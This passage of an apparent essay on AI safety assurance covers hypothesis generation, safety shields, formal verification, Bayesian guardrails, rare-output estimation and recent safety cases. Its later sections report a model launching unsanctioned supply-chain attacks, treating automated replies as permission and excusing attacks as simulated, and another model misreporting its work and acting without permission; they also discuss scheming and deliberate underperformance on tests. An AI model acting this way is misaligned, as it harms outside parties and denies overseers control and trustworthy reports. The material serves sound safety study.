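2. The most active memories blend into a composite, a rough picture of what usually lay behind such cases.
3. The person compares this composite with the hypotheses she knows, such as particular diseases, and retrieves those that match it well.
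4. A retrieved hypothesis joins a small set of leading contenders if it is more active than the weakest one there. Working memory limits the size of the set, and the search stops after a certain number of failed attempts.
5. The person judges how probable each contender is by comparing it only with the others in the set.
6. She then looks for information that would help her decide between the contenders.

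If $a_i$ is the strength of memory's support for hypothesis $i$, and $L$ is the set of leading contenders, the judged probability is roughly

$$\hat P(i)=\frac{a_i}{\sum_{j\in L}a_j}.$$

Suppose a truck is an hour late, and the dispatcher remembers evidence for traffic, a breakdown, a wrong address and theft, with strengths of 5, 3, 1 and 1. If she considers all four, she gives traffic a probability of 50%. If she thinks only of traffic and a breakdown, she gives them 62.5% and 37.5%, which leaves nothing for the other two. She then phones the garage to check whether the truck broke down, but doesn't call the police because theft hasn't occurred to her.

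On this account, when people fail to think of a hypothesis, they judge the others too probable, and the omission also affects which evidence they look for. This would help explain the pruning bias, since each named branch of a fault tree reminds people of a particular kind of failure and "all other problems" does not.

HyGene suggests that people may overlook dangers without precedent, because in the model their search starts from memories of past cases. A dispatcher who has handled a hundred flat tyres and no forged delivery orders will think of tyres first, and may stop searching before she gets to forgery. The model is less informative about hazards that people work out by reasoning. Molina and Rowland asked where CFCs end up and worked through the chemistry, so they didn't need to remember an earlier refrigerant that had damaged the ozone layer. Thomas and colleagues supported HyGene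 largely with simulations that reproduced known patterns in people's judgements, but other mechanisms might produce the same patterns.

### Immoral acts as impossible ones

The same narrowness may keep people from doing harm. In *Morality Constrains the Default Representation of What Is Possible* (2017), Jonathan Phillips and Fiery Cushman asked people whether various acts were possible for someone with a problem. Some acts were ordinary, while others were immoral, irrational, improbable or physically impossible. Some participants had to answer within a second and a half, and others had to think for at least that long before answering.

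Participants who answered quickly were more likely than those who took longer to call immoral and irrational acts impossible, even though someone could do them. If a truck driver is running late, for example, the results suggest that people who have to answer at once will tend to say he can't forge his log of driving hours, just as he can't fly the truck over the traffic. Phillips and Cushman also examined judgements of whether a person had been forced to do something, and concluded that these rely more on the quick sense of what is possible than on the considered one.

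In *How We Know What Not to Think* (2019), Phillips, Morris and Cushman review research on the actions people consider. They conclude that most actions that come to mind by default are both likely and generally valuable. Nobody could compare every possible action, so it makes sense to start with a few that usually turn out well. In later experiments, Morris, Phillips and colleagues (2021) found that people think first of options that served them well in the past, even when that success is irrelevant to the present task. People then think carefully about which of those few options to choose.

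If this is right, people are safe partly because of the options they never consider. Running over a pedestrian usually doesn't occur to a courier who is late, so he has no need to reject the idea. In the terms of the dispute over construction and filtering, people seem to construct fairly harmless options, which leaves little for their consciences to filter.

The timed experiments support this only indirectly. Participants judged acts that the researchers described to them and didn't have to think of any themselves. When they called an act impossible under time pressure, they may also have been partly expressing disapproval, as when someone says "you can't do that" to mean that it is wrong. And people do think of immoral acts when they have a strong enough motive or have seen others succeed with them. The experiments therefore suggest at most a tendency, which probably weakens with temptation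 and practice.

That tendency makes an honest reviewer worse at thinking of dangers. A dispatcher who would never forge a log may be slow to ask whether the routing program has invented a rest stop to meet the limit on driving hours. The user in Wentworth's fusion story wasn't planning to build a bomb, which may be partly why he didn't ask whether others could. The effect should be greatest for dangers that involve wrongdoing, and there is less reason to expect it for ice on a road or a weak bridge.

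A reviewer can't assume that an AI system has ruled out the options she would rule out herself. Training may have made harmful options rare, but nothing built into a program that searches widely for high-scoring plans makes it exclude the ones a decent person wouldn't think of. If she is used to human colleagues, whose worst suggestions are usually just inefficient, she could underestimate how harmful the system's worst proposals might be.

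Reflection reduced the bias in Phillips and Cushman's experiment, so giving reviewers time to reflect may help. Reviewers can also ask a more specific question than whether a plan is safe, such as how a dishonest contractor would meet the same target. In HyGene, a new cue activates different memories, which is why this could work. People from other professions would also bring different memories, so a security specialist may think of an attack that a dispatcher wouldn't.

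An AI system, such as one of OpenAI's auditors, could also add to the list, and a reviewer can often check a danger it names without trusting the system. But the fault-tree results suggest that she should write her own list before reading the system's, because the headings in the system's list may make the subject seem fully covered. She can then compare the two lists. If she named a danger that the system left out, she has a reason to look harder at both the plan and the system.

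## Can proofs or inspection of the model cover outputs nobody has seen?

Even a reviewer with an excellent list of dangers judges one output at a time, but certifying a system requires a claim about every output it could give. Mathematicians can prove such claims without checking every case. For example, we know that the sum of two even numbers is always even because it follows from the definition of an even number. Some researchers want to reason about AI systems in the same way. They try to prove what a system can do in a model of its surroundings, or to work out from its internal structure how it will behave on inputs nobody has tried.

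### Computing the safe moves first

The theorem by Oh and colleagues about perfect safety filters assumes that such a filter exists. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) shows how to build one for a simple enough world. The filter, called a *shield*, is a program that computes which actions are safe before the learning system proposes any.

Suppose a warehouse robot moves one square at a time north, south, east or west on the floor below, and must never enter C.

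| A | B: ramp down to C | C: open shaft |
|---|---|---|
| D | E | F: wet floor |
| G | H | I |

A robot on the ramp at B rolls into the shaft whatever it does, and a robot leaving F may slip north into the shaft whichever way it steers. To find the safe squares, a computer first deletes C. It then deletes every square where no move is certain to keep the robot on the remaining squares, which removes B and F. It repeats this step until there are no more squares to delete. Here one pass is enough, because each of the six squares left has at least one move that is certain to keep the robot on those six.

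In symbols, let $N(s,a)$ be the set of squares where the robot might end up, according to the model, if it takes action $a$ in square $s$. Let $W_0$ be all the squares except C. Then

$$W_{k+1}=\{\,s\in W_k:\ N(s,a)\subseteq W_k\ \text{for some action } a\,\}.$$

When the set stops shrinking, the shield permits exactly those actions that are certain to keep the robot inside it.

The six remaining squares offer 16 moves, and the shield forbids four of them: A to B, E to B, E to F and I to F. Starting from A, the robot can combine the 12 permitted moves into 5,859,375 journeys of 20 moves, and none of them reaches the shaft. A shield therefore covers journeys that the robot hasn't proposed and nobody has looked at, which a dispatcher can't do by reviewing three routes.

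It covers them only as far as the model is right. If a builder opens a second shaft at G and nobody updates the model, the shield will let the robot move there from D or H. The rule is also only about the shaft, so the shield won't stop the robot from knocking over someone standing in E.

Small errors in the model can also undermine a guarantee. Alshiekh and colleagues designed a shield for a water tank that must not overflow its 100 litres. The model assumes that the inflow is at most two litres a second and that the valve, once opened, must stay open for at least three seconds. The shield therefore keeps the valve shut when the tank holds more than 93 litres. If the inflow were really three litres a second, opening the valve at 93 litres could bring the level to 102. The guarantee ends once the tank does something that the model rules out. The mathematical construction then treats the system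 as having succeeded and permits every action, so engineers would need a separate alarm and fallback.

A shield can give the learning system a list of permitted actions (construction) or replace an unsafe action after the system proposes it (filtering). Both versions rest on the same computation and give the same guarantee. In the experiments, one robot learned to cross a 9-by-9 grid with bombs, and another learned to avoid a moving opponent on a 15-by-9 grid. The shields took two seconds and 0.6 seconds to compute, respectively, and only robots without shields broke the rules. But the researchers had given both shields an exact model of the grid. They say the main downside of their method is that it needs some model of which actions are unsafe. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is part of later work in which the system learns the model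 from experience. Such a shield again depends on whether that experience included the conditions that matter.

### A proof about a model of the world

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending this approach to much more capable systems. The proposal has three parts. A *world model* predicts the effects of the system's outputs. A *safety specification* states mathematically which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* then produces a proof that the system meets the specification, or a bound on the probability that it fails to, which holds if the world model is accurate.

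A verifier needs a world model to prove anything about the consequences of a system's outputs. Without one, it can prove only things about the inputs and outputs themselves, such as that a program never prints a password. For a self-driving car, the specification could be a book of driving rules, and the world model could describe the roads, the weather and the behaviour of other drivers. While the car is driving, monitors would check whether the model's assumptions still held, and hand control to a simpler backup system if they didn't.

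Dalrymple and colleagues grade verifiers from 0 to 10. They put automated red-teaming that uses only inputs and outputs at level 4, and consider a guarantee strong only from level 8, where the verifier can at least calculate how much it has left uncovered. At level 9 the verifier gives a sound upper bound on the probability of failure, and at level 10 the proof is also short enough for people to read.

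Errors in the world model add up over time. If the model has a chance of at most $\varepsilon$ of being wrong at each step, a system with a perfect proof for $n$ steps will meet its specification in the real world with probability at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 1 in 10,000 and the system takes one step a second. The proof guarantees a 70% chance of staying safe for an hour, but only about a 0.02% chance for a day. For a 99% guarantee over a day, $\varepsilon$ must be below about 1 in 8.6 million. The formula is pessimistic because it treats every error in the model as a disaster, but it shows why even a flawless proof may guarantee little.

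### Finding a claim and checking one

According to *Rice's theorem*, if a property depends only on what a program does, and some programs have it while others don't, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether that program has the property.

To see why, suppose a procedure could always tell whether a program will ever print a certain dangerous recipe. For any program, we can write a second one that runs the first, discards its output and then prints the recipe. The second program prints the recipe only if the first one halts. The procedure could therefore tell whether any given program halts, which is impossible.

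Proofs about a particular program can still be possible despite Rice's theorem. Programmers can write software in a way that allows a proof, as they did with seL4, a formally verified microkernel (the innermost part of an operating system). A verifier may also return "don't know", and engineers can refuse to use any program that gets this result. For a single neural network with a limit on input length, a computer could in principle try every input, so the main obstacle is the huge number of inputs rather than Rice's theorem. The theorem applies more directly to agents that write and run their own programs.

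In *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*, Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato distinguish finding a claim about a program from checking one. An *analyser* receives a program and must find a true claim about it, such as "no route is longer than 300 km". A *verifier* receives the program and a claim, and answers "true" or "don't know". Either is *sound* if it never endorses a false claim.

Anyone with a sound analyser can build an equally powerful verifier by checking whether the claim the analyser finds implies the one in question. If the set of possible claims is finite, the reverse also works for any reasonable verifier, since a computer can try every claim and combine those the verifier confirms. With infinitely many claims, the search may never end. Suppose each claim either limits route length to some whole number of kilometres or sets no limit. After a million answers of "don't know",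 the computer can't tell whether the verifier would confirm some larger limit or would never confirm one. Cousot and colleagues prove that for infinite sets of claims, no general method turns every reasonable verifier into an equally powerful analyser.

So checking can be easier than finding even when the claim covers all of a program's outputs, the case where the everyday version of the rule was weakest. An AI system that nobody trusts could propose both the claim and the proof. The program that checks the proof can be very simple. Dalrymple and colleagues say a few hundred lines written by people are enough. A correct checker will reject any false proof, but the AI system can still prove a claim that leaves out something important. For example, a valid proof that no route is longer than 300 km doesn't rule out ice on the ridge road.

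### Can engineers model the physical world?

Much of the criticism of Guaranteed Safe AI therefore concerns the world model and the specification. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson objects that physics, chemistry and biology lack anything close to complete sets of rules, and that even with such rules, a prover would need data about starting conditions that are very hard to measure. In one of his examples, engineers had a guarantee that the software on the Mars lander Perseverance would run as designed, but no proof that the craft would land safely.

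Nora Ammann, who helped write the proposal, replies in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that the model can be inexact as long as it is a *sound over-approximation*. This means it allows for everything that could happen, even if it also allows for things that couldn't. For example, a model can correctly put a temperature below 50 degrees without predicting the exact temperature. If the warehouse engineers don't know which way a robot will slip on a wet floor, they can build the model to allow for a slip in any direction.

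This caution can make a model useless. Suppose the engineers aren't sure which squares are wet, so they assume that a robot on any square might slip onto any neighbouring one. The computer deletes B and F as before, then A, E and I because they are next to those, and eventually all nine squares. The model is sound, but the robot has no permitted move. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* called it "risible" to claim that engineers will find models that are sound without being this useless. Another asked how anyone would over-approximate human psychology, which seems necessary if the danger is that an AI system will manipulate people.

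In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds said that the biological modelling some proposals need would take roughly a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Ammann suggests a narrower check to show that a virus can't infect people. A computer would compare every protein in the virus with every protein on the surface of human cells, and look for any pair that could let the virus in. The check would also reject some useful gene therapies, and she concedes that her wider plan for biological defence is too hard for now. Over-approximating in this way can simplify a problem, but nobody has shown that it simplifies this one enough.

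### What should the specification forbid?

Writing the specification can be as hard as modelling the world. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that must never offer harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on countless facts about the user and the world. Engineers could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it *believes* to be harmful, but then they would need a reliable way to extract its beliefs. If they choose something easier to measure, they face Turner's problem of a system that exploits its grader.

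Ammann replies that a specification can list conditions to avoid, such as an overloaded power line, without covering everything people value. In some designs, the verifier only has to check that, a couple of steps ahead, a simpler backup controller could still take over and restore safety. It doesn't have to show that the main system is safe in the long run. A truck driver could similarly enter only roads that have a place to turn round. AI systems could also look for gaps in a specification by generating cases that satisfy it but would surprise the people who wrote it.

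These replies are convincing for systems that people already understand well, and Ammann limits her claim to such systems. She recommends the method for power grids and supply chains but considers it unpromising for chatbots, because language is too open-ended. These limits exclude much of what people now use AI for. They also exclude Wentworth's fusion generator, because a specification would have protected its user only if somebody had thought to mention bombs in it.

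It seems unfair to argue, as the commenter who called the claim risible also did, that monitoring a system in use would be pointless if its developers really had a guarantee. The guarantee depends on the model being right, so it makes sense to watch for signs that the model is wrong. But a monitor helps only if the error affects something it measures early enough for the backup to work.

### Verified software first

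The largest practical test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a programme run by ARIA, the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Dalrymple designed it, and he explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that its plans changed considerably in November 2025. ARIA had intended to pay a team to develop specialised AI systems that could build world models and proofs. It cancelled this work because general-purpose models were improving so quickly that Dalrymple expected them to acquire many of the necessary skills anyway.

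ARIA moved its effort into tools for producing and checking proofs, and widened their use from physical control systems to software and hardware. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect connections such as those between parts of a power grid. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2*, the tools should let "fleets of AI agents" produce verified work much faster. To illustrate what agents can do, the thesis cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 rewrote a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit on its own, a job that might take engineers two to 17 weeks. However, rewriting a program does not prove it correct. One call for proposals described on ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page treated the practicality of large-scale cyber defence with these methods as a hypothesis to test.

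Software is a sensible place to start, because people designed the rules that computers follow and can write most of them down. A proof about a firewall can cover every message that anyone might send, including attacks nobody has invented, as long as the hardware works as the proof assumes. But the proof covers only the firewall, not the agents that wrote it, which could still do harm in any task without a specification. Hatfield-Dodds likes the idea of verified tools for this kind of work, but doesn't consider them a substitute for making AI systems safe.

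### A guardrail that considers several theories

When nobody knows which world model is right, engineers can check each action against many models. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, proposes a guardrail that blocks an action if its probability of harm is too high under any model that is still plausible given the evidence.

Suppose the dispatcher thinks there is a 5% chance that the ridge road is icy, and that it is otherwise dry. A truck has a 0.1% chance of crashing on a dry road and a 20% chance on an icy one, so the average risk is about 1.1%. If the firm accepts risks up to 5%, a dispatcher who went by the average would send the truck. The guardrail would stop it, because ice is plausible and the 20% risk on an icy road is well above the firm's limit.

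To turn this into a guarantee, let $P(i)$ be the probability that theory $i$ has at the start, and $P(i\mid D_t)$ its probability after the evidence $D_t$ collected up to time $t$. Let $h_i(x)$ be the probability of harm from action $x$ according to theory $i$, and let $i^*$ be the true theory. Evidence can count against the true theory by bad luck, but it rarely does so strongly. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the following holds at all times:

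$$P(i^*\mid D_t)\ \ge\ \delta\,P(i^*).$$

It follows that the true probability of harm has an upper bound that doesn't require knowing which theory is true:

$$h_{i^*}(x)\ \le\ \sup_i\ \frac{P(i\mid D_t)\,h_i(x)}{\delta\,P(i^*)}.$$

The right-hand side is at least as large as the true theory's term, which is at least $h_{i^*}(x)$ because of the first inequality. The guardrail can also ignore any theory whose probability has fallen below $\delta P(i^*)$. If the true theory started at 1% and $\delta$ is 5%, this threshold is 0.05%, so the guardrail never has to consider more than 2,000 theories at once. Nobody knows $P(i^*)$, so developers would have to guess how low to set the threshold. A lower threshold is less likely to exclude the true theory, but the guardrail will block more harmless actions.

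All of this requires the true theory to be in the set. If it isn't, as in van Fraassen's bad lot, $P(i^*)$ is zero and the bound is infinite, so it no longer limits anything. Suppose the dispatcher considers the valley road instead, which is equally safe in dry and icy weather. A flood has weakened one of its bridges, but none of her theories includes floods. Every theory gives a tiny risk, so the guardrail lets the truck go. More evidence about the weather won't help, because updating only redistributes probability among the theories she already has.

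She could add a theory called "something else", but she would have to give it a probability of harm. At zero, the theory would never stop a truck, and at 100% it would stop every truck for as long as it remained plausible. Developers could also test whether all the theories fit the evidence badly, which would suggest that one is missing. But that works only if the missing danger leaves some trace before it does harm.

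*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes the kind of system that Bengio and his colleagues would like to put behind such a guardrail, a *Scientist AI* that would explain what it observes and estimate probabilities but would not pursue goals of its own. Calculating the exact probabilities of a large set of theories is usually infeasible, so a neural network would have to approximate them. Dalrymple and colleagues expect the approximation to improve with more computing power. Until it is exact, the network's errors add to the risk that the bound allows.

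### Rare outputs in small language models

A guardrail treats the AI system as a sealed box and reasons about the world around it. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, wants to open the box. Its work on rare outputs began with Wu and Hilton's *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024). For a model $M$, inputs $x$ drawn from a known distribution $\mathcal D$, and a test $C$ that equals 1 if an output has some property, they want to estimate

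$$\Pr_{x\sim\mathcal D}\left[C(M(x))=1\right].$$

For very rare outputs, plain sampling can't even distinguish a probability of $10^{-10}$ from one of $10^{-20}$.

Wu and Hilton compared two ways to estimate how often small language models, with one to four layers, would produce a particular rare output. The output was the single word or word fragment to which the model gave the highest probability of coming next. The first method, a form of importance sampling, searched for inputs that led to the rare output. The second extrapolated from the model's internal activations on ordinary inputs. Both were more accurate than plain sampling, but importance sampling did better, and it still relied on finding examples of the behaviour.

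*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) addresses the same problem by estimating the probability of a rare event in stages. If one input in ten reaches the first stage, one in ten of those reaches the second, and so on, an event six stages away has a probability of one in a million. Each stage is common enough to measure by sampling from the inputs that reached the previous one. But the method needs a score that rises as an input gets closer to the behaviour, and inputs close to a hidden trigger may not score any higher than others.

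The 2026 paper also criticises how researchers had judged these estimates. Earlier measures of error failed when an estimate was zero, and Wu and Hilton's correction for this required knowing the true probabilities. *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* points out a different flaw in the more familiar mean squared error. For an event with a probability of $10^{-10}$, an estimate from a million samples has a mean squared error of about $10^{-16}$. Guessing zero without looking at the model gives a squared error of $10^{-20}$, which is 10,000 times smaller, even though zero is the most misleading answer possible for a rare catastrophe.

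### Estimates that don't rely on seen behaviour

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has since turned to simpler networks and a stricter aim. It calls an estimate *mechanistic* if the estimate doesn't rely on the assumption that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* illustrates this with the question of how many whole numbers up to $2^{30}$, or about a billion, have an even number of prime factors.

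Suppose someone checks 1,000 of these numbers and finds that 520 have an even number of prime factors. A pollster would estimate that 52% of all the numbers do. Someone making a mechanistic estimate would start from a mathematical reason to expect about half, and would assume that the result for one number is no evidence about the others. The 1,000 results would then change the estimate only for the numbers checked, so the estimate for the whole billion would rise from 50% to 50.000002%.

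The same attitude would make sense towards an AI system that might behave well only while people are watching. A thousand good answers would be evidence only about those answers, and any claim about the system's other answers would have to be based on how the network works.

In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, ARC describes a method that estimates a network's average output without running the network once. It starts from the distribution of the inputs and calculates approximately how each layer changes it. The first layer is easy to work out by hand. Suppose a neuron adds three times one input to four times another, then replaces any negative result with zero. If both inputs follow independent standard bell curves, the sum follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{3^2+4^2}=5$, and the neuron's average output is

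$$\frac{5}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\approx 1.99.$$

An estimate from running 10,000 random inputs through the neuron would typically be off by about 0.03. Deeper layers are harder because their inputs no longer follow bell curves exactly or vary independently. ARC's method tracks some of these departures, and for wide networks it gives more accurate estimates than sampling. However, the networks in this result have random weights, so they are untrained.

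For a trained network, the estimator would need to know what structure training added. *Competing with sampling* gives an example of how useful this knowledge could be. Suppose a catastrophe happens only if three independent conditions hold at once, each with a probability of one in a million. The chance of all three is $10^{-18}$, so sampling would take about $10^{18}$ trials to find one case. Someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate each probability with about three million samples and multiply the results.

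If the conditions share a cause, this estimate could be badly wrong. A single trigger that sets off all three would raise the probability to as much as one in a million, a trillion times the estimate. Butler and Finelli encountered the same problem with separately written programs that failed together. ARC acknowledges that its estimates can be terrible when an assumption of independence is false. It conjectures that such a failure always has a structural reason, and that an estimator could correct for it if somebody pointed the reason out. In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar (2025) proposes random networks as a setting for studying a formal version of this idea.

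It may be impossible to work out why a network behaves as it does from the finished network alone. Most cryptographers believe that a programmer can disguise any program so thoroughly that nobody could feasibly learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. If a network's weights could hide a dangerous behaviour in this way, inspecting them would be no better than testing. ARC therefore wants to watch the whole training process and record each piece of structure as it forms. It would then use these records to estimate the probability of a catastrophe, and train the network to reduce that estimate. But ARC does not yet fully understand any non-trivial example of using structure to improve an estimate. The plan also needs a mathematical definition of bad behaviour, so it faces the same difficulty as any other method that needs a specification. ARC says it has spent very little time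 on this definition.

### How large are the models?

Shields can work with large networks because they don't look inside them. Alshiekh and colleagues put one around a deep neural network that played the video game *Seaquest* from images of the screen. The shield used only the submarine's depth, its oxygen and the number of divers on board, and it enforced two rules about when to surface. Such methods are harder to use in complicated environments like a chatbot's, which includes everyone who might read its answers.

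The obstacle for methods that look inside a network is the network's size. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, the speaker describes training a network to add numbers, extracting what it had learned as an ordinary Python program, and proving that the program adds any two numbers correctly. He calls this a toy example. Besides its work on random networks, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) reports progress on trained two-layer networks in *Competing with sampling*. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of small trained models, some of which nobody has yet fully explained, although they have fewer than 1,500 parameters and large language models have billions.

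## What recent safety cases and release decisions rested on

Developers can't yet prove that a large language model is safe or fully analyze its internals, so they rely heavily on tests of its behavior when deciding whether to release it. How useful the tests are depends on whether they have to show that the model can't do something harmful, that it won't, or that somebody will notice in time if it does.

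### An argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not scheme

In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that the company's language model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to do severe harm by *scheming*, which means covertly pursuing aims its developers didn't intend. If a model lacks that ability, developers don't have to settle the harder question of whether it would scheme if it could.

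Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, describe an argument with two premises. One is that a scheming model could do severe harm only if it had both situational awareness, roughly an understanding of what it is and what situation it is in, and stealth on a par with the most skilled humans. DeepMind supported this with earlier research and its own analysis of threats. The other premise is that Gemini lacked at least one of these abilities, which DeepMind inferred from tests on tasks that stood in for them. With $H$ for severe harm through scheming, $T$ for stealth and $A$ for awareness, the argument is

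$$H\Rightarrow(T\wedge A),\qquad \neg T\vee\neg A,\qquad\text{therefore}\quad\neg H.$$

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. The argument also seems to have some room for error, since the conclusion holds if Gemini lacks either ability. Suppose the tests leave a 10% chance that Gemini has each ability. If those chances are independent, there is only a 1% chance that it has both. But if the model might have failed both sets of tests for the same reason, the chance that it has both could be as high as 10%.

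In its safety case, DeepMind concluded that Gemini couldn't do certain things because it hadn't done them in tests, but the reviewers point out that DeepMind had no proof that the model wasn't underperforming on purpose. Suppose a model without an ability always fails the test for it, while a model with the ability passes 95% of the time if it tries. A failed test then cuts the odds that the model has the ability by a factor of 20. But if an able model would fail on purpose nine times out of ten, a failed test cuts those odds by less than 10%. The tests were for stealth and awareness, which a model would also need to fail on purpose undetected, so they are weakest against the models that DeepMind most needs to detect. DeepMind could reduce this doubt by training a copy of the model to pass the tests, because a copy that still failed would probably lack the ability.

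The reviewers concluded that the tests gave moderate support to the narrow claim that Gemini didn't reliably show the two abilities on DeepMind's tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked them in real use. They considered the awareness tests narrow, and the stealth tests less independent of one another than their number suggested.

The reviewers also disputed the premise that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. DeepMind had reasoned that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging a company, so an AI system under similar oversight would have to be just as skilled. The reviewers cited two accidents in which someone with access to an important system made a harmful change without hiding anything, and the usual controls didn't stop it. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers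 and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In 2012, a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out more than four million orders within 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million.

Knight Capital's loss falls short of the reviewers' threshold for severe harm, which they set at $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths or thousands of casualties. CrowdStrike's clearly exceeds it. DeepMind could object that a saboteur has to get past people who are looking for sabotage, while someone who makes an honest mistake does not. But a scheming model might need to get only one bad change accepted, and could pass it off as a mistake afterwards. The example therefore suggests that DeepMind set the required level of stealth too high, though it doesn't show that a schemer needs none. If so, a model could fail every test of top human-level stealth and still be stealthy enough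 to cause severe harm.

The reviewers had trouble establishing what the safety case covered. It applied to "internal deployment", which could mean a few research teams or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees and products such as Android and Gmail. It didn't specify whether "the model" included tools and long-term memory. It also had no clear expiry date, even though it relied on the model lacking certain abilities. Developers are working to improve some of those abilities because they make a model more useful.

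DeepMind explained its main claim to the reviewers before they started, and the reviewers gave DeepMind the chance to comment on a draft. DeepMind's researchers had already published a list of possible weaknesses in their argument, but they expected the argument to hold in the near future. The reviewers replied that DeepMind hadn't estimated the remaining risk or explained why it was acceptable.

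The reviewers' broadest conclusion is that behavioural tests of a model whose workings nobody understands can't, on their own, justify a decision where a mistake could do serious harm. They also want evidence about how a company builds and manages its models, as is usual in aviation and nuclear power. This standard may be too strict for DeepMind's paper, since the reviewers couldn't tell whether the company had used the paper to decide on a release or had published it only as research. They called the paper unusually explicit compared with most public justifications for releasing a model, and that openness allowed outsiders to find the gaps.

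Companies that build products on someone else's model usually have less to examine. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, a follow-up to the review, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) report that developers don't give customers safety cases for the models they sell. If the delivery firm bought its routing program from such a developer, it would have to argue that its trucks are safe without knowing why the developer considered the model safe.

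### GPT-6 Astra in simulated hacking exercises

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, examined how a model would behave rather than what it was capable of. AI agents had attacked real software projects unrelated to their assignments during tests of their hacking skills. Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) tested whether OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra would do the same in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*. A supply-chain attack tampers with outside software that the real target depends on.

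The researchers had an AI model write 100 scenarios in which Astra had to solve a difficult hacking exercise against a named target. In each one, internet access seemed to have been left on by accident, and earlier attempts had failed. Most scenarios opened with a summary of that earlier work, so the researchers could study the late stages of a long task without running all of it. Other models simulated the replies to everything Astra did, and no attack could reach a real system. The researchers ran each scenario five times, for up to 200 turns. They switched off the classifiers that OpenAI uses to block harmful hacking, to see Astra's own behaviour.

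Astra tried to deliver malicious code to an outside project in 29% of runs. The rate was 6% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and 0% for GPT-5.5, which the researchers tested on fewer scenarios. Some runs ended before the model had finished, so longer runs might have produced higher rates.

The wording of the task strongly affected how often Astra attacked. In the ten scenarios that had led to the most trouble in early testing, it carried out a full attack in 26 of 50 runs. When the researchers added the sentence "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope", it did so in 4 of 49. If those 49 runs were independent, the true rate with the extra sentence could be anywhere from about 2% to 20%. The uncertainty is wider than that because the runs come from only ten scenarios and so aren't independent. Real instructions also vary far more than this, so neither 29% nor 8% is a good forecast of how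 often Astra would attack outsiders in ordinary work.

In the same ten scenarios, Astra asked for permission to do something specific in 82% of runs. It always received an automated reply telling it to continue and use its best judgement, which is standard in tests of agents that work alone. In 44% of runs, it treated that reply as permission, in some cases after noting that no human had written it. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked, so Astra, which had the highest rate of attacks, was also the only model that gave an overseer the chance to refuse. A score that counts only completed attacks omits these requests, which matter a great deal to a company deciding whether to have a person answer them.

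Astra often considered whether its surroundings were simulated, and sometimes gave this possibility as a reason an attack was acceptable. Souly and colleagues think this may explain part of the increase over earlier models. But Astra also attacked targets it had described as probably real. Some of the flaws it claimed to find in the simulation didn't exist, so it may have been looking for an excuse to attack. For example, it counted 63 characters in a string of 64 and concluded that the string was fake.

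Souly and colleagues describe coverage as one of the main remaining limitations. They tested a limited number of scenarios for one very specific kind of behaviour, so they consider it very unlikely that they found every relevant kind. This hardly weakens their findings about Astra, because a few complete attacks are enough to show that it will sometimes carry them out. The limitation matters much more for GPT-5.5, because its score of 0% comes from a small set of similar scenarios and doesn't show how the model would behave in others.

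The researchers acknowledge that OpenAI's classifiers would probably have blocked much of this behaviour in ordinary use. The change from one model to the next still matters, because to keep the risk where it was with Sol, OpenAI would need to cut the share of attacks its filter misses to about a fifth of what it was. Souly and colleagues similarly conclude that defences outside the model, such as isolation and monitoring, are becoming more important.

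### The model OpenAI didn't release

OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra less than a month after releasing its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said in an interview that the company did so because the new model had done worse than GPT-6 Astra in two ways in internal tests. It wasn't always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and it would press on with a task without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

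Testers need more than a model's final answer to make these findings about outputs. If a model falsely reports running a check, the report may look perfect, and a tester can detect the falsehood only by comparing the report with a record of the model's actions. One false report detected this way is enough to show that the model sometimes misleads people, and a developer can postpone a release without knowing why the model does so.

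Clean results would have been much harder to interpret. They would have left the usual doubts about rare failures, untested faults and tests the model recognises, and they couldn't have ruled out dishonesty about matters the testers had no record of.

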